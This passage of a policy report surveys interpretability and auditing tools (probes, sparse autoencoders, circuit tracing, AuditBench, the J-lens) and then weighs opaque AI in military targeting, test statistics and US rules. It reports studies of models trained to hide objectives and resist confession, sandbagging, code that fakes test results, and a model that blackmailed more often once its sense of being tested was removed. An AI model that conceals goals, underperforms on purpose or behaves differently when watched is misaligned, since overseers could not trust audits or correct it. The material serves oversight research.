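*ĥ* = *Bf* + *b*

Training adjusts the matrices *A* and *B* and the offsets *a* and *b* to minimise

size(*h* − *ĥ*)² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, so most features are zero for any given input, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty. The list of features is usually much longer than the list of activations, so separate features can represent the unrelated properties that a single neuron can encode. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature has its highest values and give it a name, such as "river crossings".

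An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without finding the features the model uses. Suppose two activations have the values (2, 2), and the autoencoder has three features: "artillery" for the direction (1, 0), "bridges" for (0, 1) and "river crossings" for (0.71, 0.71). It can reconstruct the activations exactly from artillery and bridges at 2 each, a total of 4, or almost exactly from river crossings alone at about 2.8. If the penalty on the total is strong enough, training favours river crossings. If the model computes with artillery and bridges separately, the inspector then sees a "river crossings" feature that the model does not use.

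Autoencoders have also done poorly at some practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether they could help detect harmful requests to a language model. Detectors that used a few autoencoder features could fit the training examples well but did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe on new kinds of request. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. An inspector who already knows what to look for should therefore probably start with a probe and use an autoencoder mainly to get ideas about what else to look for.

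A small follow-up to the Marks experiment, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found 43 features that distinguished responses in which a model hid its behaviour from those in which it confessed. The difference disappeared when the analysis pooled the whole conversation instead of covering only the model's own responses. Some of the features reflected ordinary language patterns that the deceptive training had amplified. A monitor that used such features might therefore miss concealment in conversations of a different length, or flag harmless text with similar wording.

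### Circuit tracing

Probes and autoencoders describe what a model's activations contain. *Circuit tracing* tries to show how features at one stage produce features at the next, and finally the output. A common approach estimates how much one feature *p* contributed to a later feature *q* on a particular input:

contribution of *p* to *q* ≈ *p* × ∂*q*/∂*p*

The second factor is the rate at which *q* changes when *p* changes slightly. Researchers calculate this for many pairs of features, discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

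The toy vehicle network from the beginning of this report is small enough to trace completely. For a moving vehicle with a cold engine in a convoy, the unit *u* = 2M − 2H − C equals 1. Movement contributes 2, the convoy contributes −1, and the cold engine (H = 0) contributes nothing. The diagram correctly shows that movement led to the flag through *u*. But it omits *v*, which is zero for this vehicle, so like the anchor it covers only half of the network's rule.

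Circuit graphs of a large language model are incomplete even for the input they describe. Researchers usually replace part of the model with features that only approximate its activations, and whatever the features fail to reconstruct appears in the graph as unexplained error. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The missing part of a circuit matters as much to a safety argument as the visible part, because a second pathway could produce the same dangerous output after engineers had blocked the first.

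### Testing the tools on more models

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned a model's hidden objective cannot be tested on that model again. Anthropic therefore built the AI agents described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) to do the auditing. One of them holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

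*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through thousands of conversations that demonstrated it, and to others through 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. Before this training, the models taught through documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those taught through conversations on about 9 per cent. With the stronger method, these rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

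The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate language model that was given the answer checked whether any was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

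| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied inputs | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with varied inputs | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with varied inputs | The auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
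| Honesty steering | Software shifts the activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need the model's weights. In each, a second language model wrote a wide range of inputs and gave the agent all the results. User sampling exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated such users. None of the tools that read activations helped the agent find this behaviour.

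Tools with internal access did help on some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two query-based tools. On models given the stronger concealment training, internal tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

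These results seem to contradict the experiment with human teams, where the query-only team failed. The results differ partly because the best query-based tools need more than a chat window. A supplier may not let customers write the beginning of the model's answer or turn off the chat format, so a contract for "query access" should specify whether that access includes these functions.

The agent's own limits also affected the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but did not reach the correct answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did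 not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Expert human auditors might use internal tools better, so AuditBench is stronger evidence about how hard the tools are to use than about what internal access can reveal.

How the hidden behaviour got into the model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Models trained on conversations, with the stronger concealment training, were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real cases may be harder still. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas an objective that developed gradually throughout training might leave no concentrated trace.

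AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms, because all 56 models had something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, the three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. With only two harmless models, the true rate of false alarms could also be as high as 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

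Another problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that neither queries nor simple internal methods could consistently distinguish sandbagging models from models that were just weak. Further training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the weak models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

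### Reading words from the middle of a model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The method needs neither a named target nor a trained autoencoder. For each layer, it estimates which words the current activations make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

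The researchers first measure how a small change in a layer's activations affects the activations in the final layer. They do this at many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at position *t* in the layer under study, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list in the last layer at the same position or a later one. *J* is a table of numbers that stays fixed from then on. To read the activations for a new input, the researchers calculate

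lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

*Jh* estimates the final activations that *h* would tend to produce, and norm rescales them. *U* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, giving a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many texts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from what happens to follow in one passage.

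Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the hidden-objective model from the 2025 experiment. They gave it neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the biases, and questions about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt, just before the model answered. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the objective. The *logit lens*, an older method that applies *U* to the middle layers without the correction *J*, found neither word in the hidden-objective model.

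This is an advance on the earlier tools because traces of the objective showed up even on unrelated inputs. But the researchers already knew the objective and used that knowledge to choose the two words they counted. Most of the other top words were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". An inspector who didn't know the objective would have had to notice those two words in a list of 25 and guess what they meant. Nobody repeated the blind test with new teams using the lens.

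The choice of inputs mattered in another experiment, on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the model received an ordinary request for code to validate credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Later safety training weakened but did not eliminate these signs. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed nothing unusual. If a military model misbehaved only when it planned air strikes, an inspector who tested it with civilian questions could therefore miss the problem.

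Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to change a model's activations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while it read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from its activations, much as in the probe example, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its written reasoning also described the scenario as a test much less often. It still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on signs that it was in a test. An inspector who could only query the model would have recorded a perfect result. The experiment is a strong argument for allowing inspectors to modify a model's internals, because reading them would not have revealed what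 the model does when those signs are missing.

The lens reads only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also does not show how concepts relate, so "convoy", "attack" and "civilian" would appear together whether the model had represented an attack on civilians or by them. Some readings make no sense. The words account for only a small part of the model's activations, never more than 10 per cent of the variation beyond what random directions explain. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic computation passes through the part that the lens can read, and they suggest that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

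### What an inspector of a military model could conclude

None of these experiments used a military model or task. The models were commercial or open chat assistants, and the hidden behaviours concerned recipes, flattery, programming and similar matters. The behaviour closest to a military concern was a preference for Russian interests, which affected policy discussions and not operational plans. Applying the results to a model that ranks targets or drafts orders is therefore an extrapolation.

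An inspector with the weights, an unmodified copy of the original model and realistic test inputs could still establish some things today. A probe could show that the activations contain specific information, such as whether a message comes from an exercise, provided the inspector checks the probe on messages that differ in format and origin from those used to train it. Removing that information could show whether particular outputs depend on it. If the supplier had fine-tuned a public model for a narrow purpose, comparing the original and fine-tuned models could reveal what the extra training was about. If any tool suggests a hidden behaviour, the inspector can confirm it by finding inputs that produce it, which is solid evidence even if nobody can explain the mechanism.

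An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a hidden objective. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit never flags a clean model. If it detects 58 per cent of the models with hidden objectives, as the best tool in AuditBench did, 42 of them remain among the 942 that pass. The risk that a passing model has a hidden objective falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent success rate for the hardest models, 78 remain among 978, and the risk is still about 8 per cent. Both risk figures are optimistic, because AuditBench counted a run as a success if any one of ten guesses was right, and a real inspector would not know which guess was right.

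An inspector would still have to guess why a language model recommended one long plan over another. Circuit tracing covers short stretches of text, and no current tool can assemble the thousands of steps behind a plan into a complete account. The inspector also couldn't tell whether a feature found in unclassified text means the same thing in classified reports until someone had tested it on them. Armed forces are already adopting these models, but AI companies have estimated that it could take five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memorandum *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

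## The case for accepting opaque systems that test well

If reliable ways of reading a large model's internals are five to ten years away, a rule against opaque systems would keep most modern neural models out of military decisions until then. Opponents of such a rule argue that armies have never required this kind of understanding. A handler cannot look into a dog's mind, an experienced sergeant often cannot say why a street feels wrong, and few soldiers could explain the electronics they depend on. They conclude that armies should accept an opaque model on the same terms if tests and experience show that it works.

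Much of this argument comes from the philosopher Nathan Wood. His *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) examines what explanations can do for soldiers in combat. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera ask when a commander should use an opaque system at all.

### The argument in premises

Together the two papers support an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

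1. Soldiers may responsibly rely on something whose workings they cannot explain, as long as they can predict how it will behave where they intend to use it.
2. Opacity does not by itself make a system unpredictable. Training and testing in many situations can make an opaque system predictable in most of them.
3. Explanations help the engineers who build and repair a system, but they add little for the people who use it in combat.
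4. Someone who has trained with a particular system for a long time can learn when it is likely to fail, and can restrict its use accordingly.
5. Commanders have a limited capacity for judgement. Refusing to use an opaque system can exhaust that capacity and lead to worse decisions than using it would.
6. Opacity alone is therefore no reason to forbid a system. Armed forces may use one if they have tested it thoroughly, if a person who knows it well decides when to use it, and if no simpler means would do.

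Wood's main example of predictability without explanation is the combat assault dog. Its handler knows when it will behave normally and when it may not. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general, but will probably predict this dog's behavior less well. Wood also describes his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. Wood can tell from the sniff when Buddy has found food and needs the leash. He could describe that sniff to a stranger as "faster and more frantic", but the stranger would not know what to compare it with.

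Predictability here has a limited meaning, which Wood illustrates with an example from a United Nations report, a drone that maps unknown tunnels. Nobody can say in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, and the same would be true of a soldier sent to map them. Wood asks only whether the drone's handlers can predict what it would do if it met a given obstacle.

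Wood's case against explanations in combat depends on who would read them. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody reads them during the mission. If a person does supervise it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long. Wood repeats an example of Cynthia Rudin's in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and give a system to people who have never trained with it.

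The USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which a more transparent system would have fixed. The case is good evidence that transparency is not enough. But it also shows that a trained crew can misuse a system it works with every day, which is a problem for anyone who relies on familiarity instead of transparency.

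Wood and Rebera add that fatigue and stress use up a person's judgement. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threat but not a second front or sabotage in her rear. If simpler systems and colleagues cannot relieve her, she may hand some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles and drones, to an opaque system. In their view, she should end the day with almost no judgement left, because having plenty left would mean she had delegated too much.

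Nobody can measure an officer's exhaustion directly, and an exhausted officer may be the worst judge of it. Wood and Rebera accept that the assessment is subjective and depends on honesty and courage, and they expect superiors to withhold opaque systems from officers who lack these qualities. They also hold that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system, and that one who is unsure how it works should first look for a deterministic system or a human subordinate. Their position therefore permits opaque systems much more narrowly than the view that good test results are enough.

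### Speed, accuracy and rivals

Supporters of military AI make three further arguments, the first of which is about speed. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that the United States carried out precision strikes in Iran in 2026 faster than ever before in its modern history, and that AI seems to have made this possible.

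Speed is only useful if the output is good or someone can check it in time. Some of the DASH-2 plans would not have worked. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo for repeated targeting errors, and cites its goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. No officer can examine a target in that time, with or without an explanation. The argument from speed is much stronger when the enemy sets the deadline, as with a missile already in flight, than when an army sets its own deadline.

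Requiring a readable model when an opaque one is more accurate leads to more deaths. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) note a similar drawback of strict rule-based checks, which can make a military system less effective. Suppose that a readable rule stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles and an opaque model stops 95 per cent. In an attack with 40 missiles, four get past the rule and two get past the model. It would be hard to justify the deaths caused by the two additional missiles on the grounds that nobody could explain the better system.

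Testers need to show that the difference is real, though, since Rudin argues that readable models often do just as well. If they try each system on 100 missiles and get these results, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the model's 5-point lead could be chance. With 1,000 trials each, the margin falls to about 2.3 points. Simple rules can also compete in missile defence. Wood points out that existing close-in weapons, which shoot down missiles near a ship or base, mostly use speed and heading and need no AI.

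The argument from rivals is that an army that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to eye in AI* links the Pentagon's interest in AI to the fear of losing its advantage over China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. A rival's lack of scruple can be a reason to build faster defences, but it does not make an unreliable targeting model more reliable, and an army gains nothing by copying a bad system. Ignorance also makes the argument more persuasive. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) warns that policymakers who do not know what these weapons can do may overestimate them for fear of investing too little.

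### What 3,000 trials without a failure establish

All of these arguments need evidence that the system works. The best result a test can produce is a long run of trials without a failure. Call the system's unknown failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

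(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

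Whether a 0.1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often the system acts. At that rate, a missile defence that faces 200 missiles has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once, and a program that classifies a million people would make about 1,000 mistakes. British assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station wanted its protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 tests to show this with 99 per cent confidence. The formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives about 46,000.

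Knowledge of how a system works can reduce the number of trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from the assessors' confidence *θ*, before any trials, that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal *ε*. It then looks for the most pessimistic belief consistent with that confidence. For independent trials, this approach gives the following confidence that the rate is no higher than a required bound *b*, after *n* trials without a failure:

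confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 0.01 per cent and the required bound is 0.1 per cent. Assessors who begin 90 per cent confident that the system meets the goal need about 830 trials without a failure to become 95 per cent confident that it meets the bound, while those who begin only 50 per cent confident need about 3,270. With ordinary software, some of that initial confidence can come from reading the design and the code. Assessors of an opaque model have much less to read, so they have to make up the difference with more trials.

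The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the 3,000 trials are video frames from 30 flights, and all the frames from one flight share the same weather, camera and vehicles, they may contain little more information than 30 trials would. The bound for 30 trials is 9.5 per cent.

### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. If 2,970 of the 3,000 trials took place in clear air and 30 in smoke, all without a failure, the bound for smoke alone is again 9.5 per cent. If half of the targets in a real battle are in smoke, the overall failure rate could then be nearly 5 per cent despite the perfect test record. If nobody had tested the system in smoke, it could fail every time there, and the overall rate could be 50 per cent.

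Testers can partly correct for differences between test conditions and the conditions a system will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a method in which testers estimate how often each operating condition will occur, then either choose test cases at random in those proportions or re-weight existing results to match them. But re-weighting cannot supply results for a condition that nobody tested, and in war the estimates may be poor because the enemy influences where and when the fighting happens.

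An Air Force experiment in 2021 shows how large the effect can be. A target recognition program worked well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but still reported 90 per cent confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. This complicates the comparison with dogs, because Wood notices when Buddy sniffs differently in response to a change, while the recogniser gave its operators no such cue and its confidence score would have misled them.

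Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, has had similar trouble. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent. Later versions may be better, and a fair comparison would need the analysts' accuracy in the same weather. But the 60 per cent average alone would not have shown how much worse Maven performed in bad weather.

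People and dogs also do worse in unfamiliar places, so a defender of opaque systems can ask why machines should face a stricter standard. Part of the answer, from Browne and Bailey, is that mechanical systems mostly fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. A soldier knows that fog makes it harder to see, but he cannot know that a camera angle will defeat a recogniser unless somebody has tried it. Software also changes faster than a dog does. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone can finish reviewing the previous version. A handler's experience may then be with a model that has since been replaced.

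Even a model that passes every relevant test can be part of a process that fails. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people. Sources told CNN that the military had used outdated intelligence from before the school was on record. It is unclear whether AI played any part in selecting the school. Air Force Times reported that former officials blamed the people who maintained the data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note identifying the building as a school was missed. Testing a model would not have revealed the stale record, nor would an explanation of its output unless it showed the age of the data.

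### When an enemy chooses the inputs

A failure rate depends on how often each kind of input appears, and an enemy can change that. Suppose a recogniser fails only on vehicles under one pattern of netting, and one vehicle in 2,000 has it. There is a 22 per cent chance that 3,000 random trials will include no such vehicle and the recogniser will pass with a perfect record. If the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting on every vehicle, the failure rate rises from 0.05 to 100 per cent. A planted backdoor works the same way, except that the enemy knows the weakness from the start.

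Such a weakness is not always easy to find. RAND, an American research organisation, tested attacks of this kind and cautioned that many of its experiments assumed the best case for the attacker, who had full knowledge of the model and could feed altered data straight into it. It also found that attacks are specific to each model. An enemy who has no copy of the model and must fool a real camera from a distance will usually do worse.

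Ordinary camouflage does not require such knowledge. In an article on the Air Force Times site, Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. He considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. He is judging the system by its conditions of use, much as Wood would recommend.

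Testers can respond by having a team search for inputs that break the system, instead of drawing inputs at random. This is worth doing, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to the results. If the team finds nothing in a month, testers learn only that this team could not find a weakness in that time. They still do not know how often the system would fail against an enemy with more time or better ideas.

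### The case for tighter limits

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most of them neuroscientists at Harvard, argue that weapons that depend on machine learning need their own rules. A model trained on many landscapes may still fail in the tropics if developers validated it only in temperate Europe, because repeated tuning fits the model to the test location. More validation in the same place can therefore worsen its performance elsewhere. They also warn that performance can drift after deployment, and that opacity makes such failures harder to notice.

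The best reply is that these are reasons for better testing and narrower permissions, and none of them requires an explanation of the model. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. An army can freeze a model's weights, use it only in regions where it has passed its tests, and repeat the tests after every update. A frozen model can still become outdated as the enemy's equipment and habits change, so this works only if testing continues.

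Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They call for international validation standards that include tests under changed conditions, and they write that real-world performance should take precedence over interpretability, which nobody has standardised for complex models. Like Wood, they think predictability matters more than explanation, but they disagree with him about how far testing can provide predictability and whether some uses should be open to testing at all.

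They would ban AI control of nuclear weapons regardless of human oversight, and ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy. They would also ban "AI generals", systems that issue orders to human soldiers. They cite growing evidence that people trust such systems too much, especially when the output is fluent and authoritative. A defender can answer that human generals are also opaque and overconfident, and that an officer can reject bad advice. That answer is somewhat convincing for routine planning, where officers know roughly what a sensible plan looks like. An Air Force official named Cropsey similarly says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that if the use is narrow enough, operators have a good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system.

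There is little evidence on how well such teams of people and machines work. The Australian Army Research Centre found little empirical support for the assumption that AI labels on objects on a screen reduce errors or improve ethical decisions. The West Point cadets who trusted an adviser more because they were told it had been extensively tested could not tell that this was false. Experience with a system should help, but only if users find out when it was wrong.

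### Responsibility for opaque decisions

Carroll, in *Own Domain Awareness*, asks whether commanders can remain accountable when a black box hides the logic behind a decision. The case of Lavender raised the legal side of this question, but there is also a moral side. Blame usually requires some control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. Suppose an opaque weapon kills a civilian for reasons nobody could have anticipated. The developer did not choose the target, the commander did not expect the error, and a machine cannot deserve blame. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame a *responsibility gap*.

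Wood and Rebera reply that a machine can take over the tasks of a human role but not its responsibility, which "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated". The commander answers for the decision to deploy, just as a handler answers for releasing a dog in a crowd even if he could not foresee the particular bite. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director of US Central Command, also says in Air Force Times that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, will ultimately be responsible.

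This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but a weaker one to the claim that the arrangement is unfair or ineffective. A commander can only take responsibility for a risk if he knows roughly what it is. *Through a Glass, Darkly* notes that there are no clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand their AI systems. If the supplier tested the recogniser from one angle and did not say so, blaming the commander mainly protects the supplier. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) argues that human agency has to be part of a system's whole life, from before development to reviews after use. On that view, the people who chose the test conditions and the threshold share the responsibility, and somebody has to record who they were.

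Secrecy makes the argument from reliability harder to accept. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which the model is opaque and military secrecy prevents outsiders from checking claims about it. The argument relies on test results in place of explanations, so if nobody outside the programme can see those results, outsiders have to trust the programme's claims about them.

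Another objection is that a commander who kills someone because of an unexplained score cannot say what that person did, though he may be able to say that such scores are usually right. Wood and Rebera themselves stress that a system may correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss reasons for restraint. Their example is the "naked soldier", a lawful target who is bathing or enjoying the sun. The best reply is that artillery crews have long killed people about whom they knew nothing. But a crew that shells a military position relies on a fact about the position that it can state, and an unexplained score provides no such fact.

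### Where the argument holds

The argument is strong for some uses and weak for others, mainly because testing can establish much more about some tasks than about others.

| | Intercepting missiles | Choosing individuals to attack | Advising on escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic trials | Many, with live targets and simulations | Few, because the true answer is often unknown | Almost none |
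| Discovering errors | Usually within minutes | Often never | Difficult, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to |
| Main inputs | Speed, heading, altitude | Phones, contacts, movements | Reports about a rival's intentions |
| Time for a separate check | Seconds | Often hours or days | Minutes to weeks |
| Cost of a wrong attack | Usually a wasted interceptor, but many deaths if the target is an airliner | The death of a civilian and perhaps of others nearby | Possibly a war |

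The case for accepting an opaque system is strongest for defence against incoming missiles. Engineers can test the system against thousands of real and simulated targets, and everyone can see which ones it stopped. An enemy can vary a missile's speed and path, but only within physical limits. People are too slow to do the job, and failing to intercept a missile also kills people. Wood makes a similar case for AI pilots in dogfights between fighter jets, where he sees little danger of hitting the wrong kind of target.

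Even here, reliability against missiles is not enough. A system that stops every missile in 3,000 trials may never have been tested on an airliner, and the *Vincennes* case shows how deadly it can be to mistake one for a threat. The case for permitting such a system is therefore strongest in airspace closed to civil traffic and for a limited period. Wood and Rebera recommend similar limits on place and time when users are unsure how a system works. A separate test should also measure how often the system fires at aircraft it should leave alone.

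Choosing individuals to attack lacks most of these advantages. Nobody can run a trial on 3,000 known militants and 3,000 known civilians, and after a strike the army may never learn whom it killed. The people the system looks for change their habits to avoid it. Commanders often have time to look for independent evidence, so they have an alternative to relying on the score. Wood and Rebera's own default would rule out such reliance in most cases, although they allow an overloaded commander to automate part of the analysis of potential targets across a whole theatre.

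The statistics hardly apply to advice on escalation. There have been few nuclear crises, each was different, and they were not independent trials, because leaders learned from earlier ones. A rival also reacts to what the advised government does, so the advice changes the situation it describes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the smaller example of an AI border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. War games can expose bad advice, but no series of games would justify claiming that a model gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 real crises. If judgement is as scarce as Wood and Rebera suppose, commanders should delegate missile interception partly to save their judgement for decisions about escalation.

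## American and British requirements for military AI

American and British public rules call for the people responsible for a military model to have an "appropriate" understanding of it, backed by tests and documents. Neither country bans a model merely because nobody can explain its outputs. Rules of this kind can require an explanation of outputs, records that allow outputs to be reconstructed, performance tests, or inspection of the model's internals. Officials in both countries have written a good deal about tests and records, but their wording on explanation is much vaguer. None of the main published rules in either country expressly requires anyone to examine a model's weights or activations.

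### American rules up to 2025

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceable principle requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" and that methods, data sources and documentation be transparent and auditable. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the principles in 2019, had written "technical experts" instead of "relevant personnel". The final wording can also include commanders and operators, but it does not state what each must know.

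The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its list of design features includes technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The directive comes closer than any other binding American weapons policy to requiring an explanation, but it sets no standard for how good the explanation must be.

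Whether the tank classifier that relied on the ground would meet these requirements depends on how strictly they are read. Its developer could open the photograph collection to auditors, document the training and describe in general terms how an image model works. On a lenient reading, that would make the technology and data transparent, auditable and explainable, even though nobody had noticed that the model responded mainly to sand. A stricter reading would require somebody to explain particular outputs, which would probably have exposed the fault.

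The directive is much more specific about testing, which must be realistic and take account of an enemy's countermeasures. The short summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, mentions testing and the human ability to intervene but not explanation. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in urgent cases. Congress has since asked for notice of such waivers and for information on legal reviews, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

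The directive applies to weapons, so a program that ranks people for a human to approve as targets, as Lavender reportedly did, falls largely outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring much more target recommendation software under the directive's tests and approvals. It would also require a careful definition, because an ordinary map display combines sensor data too.

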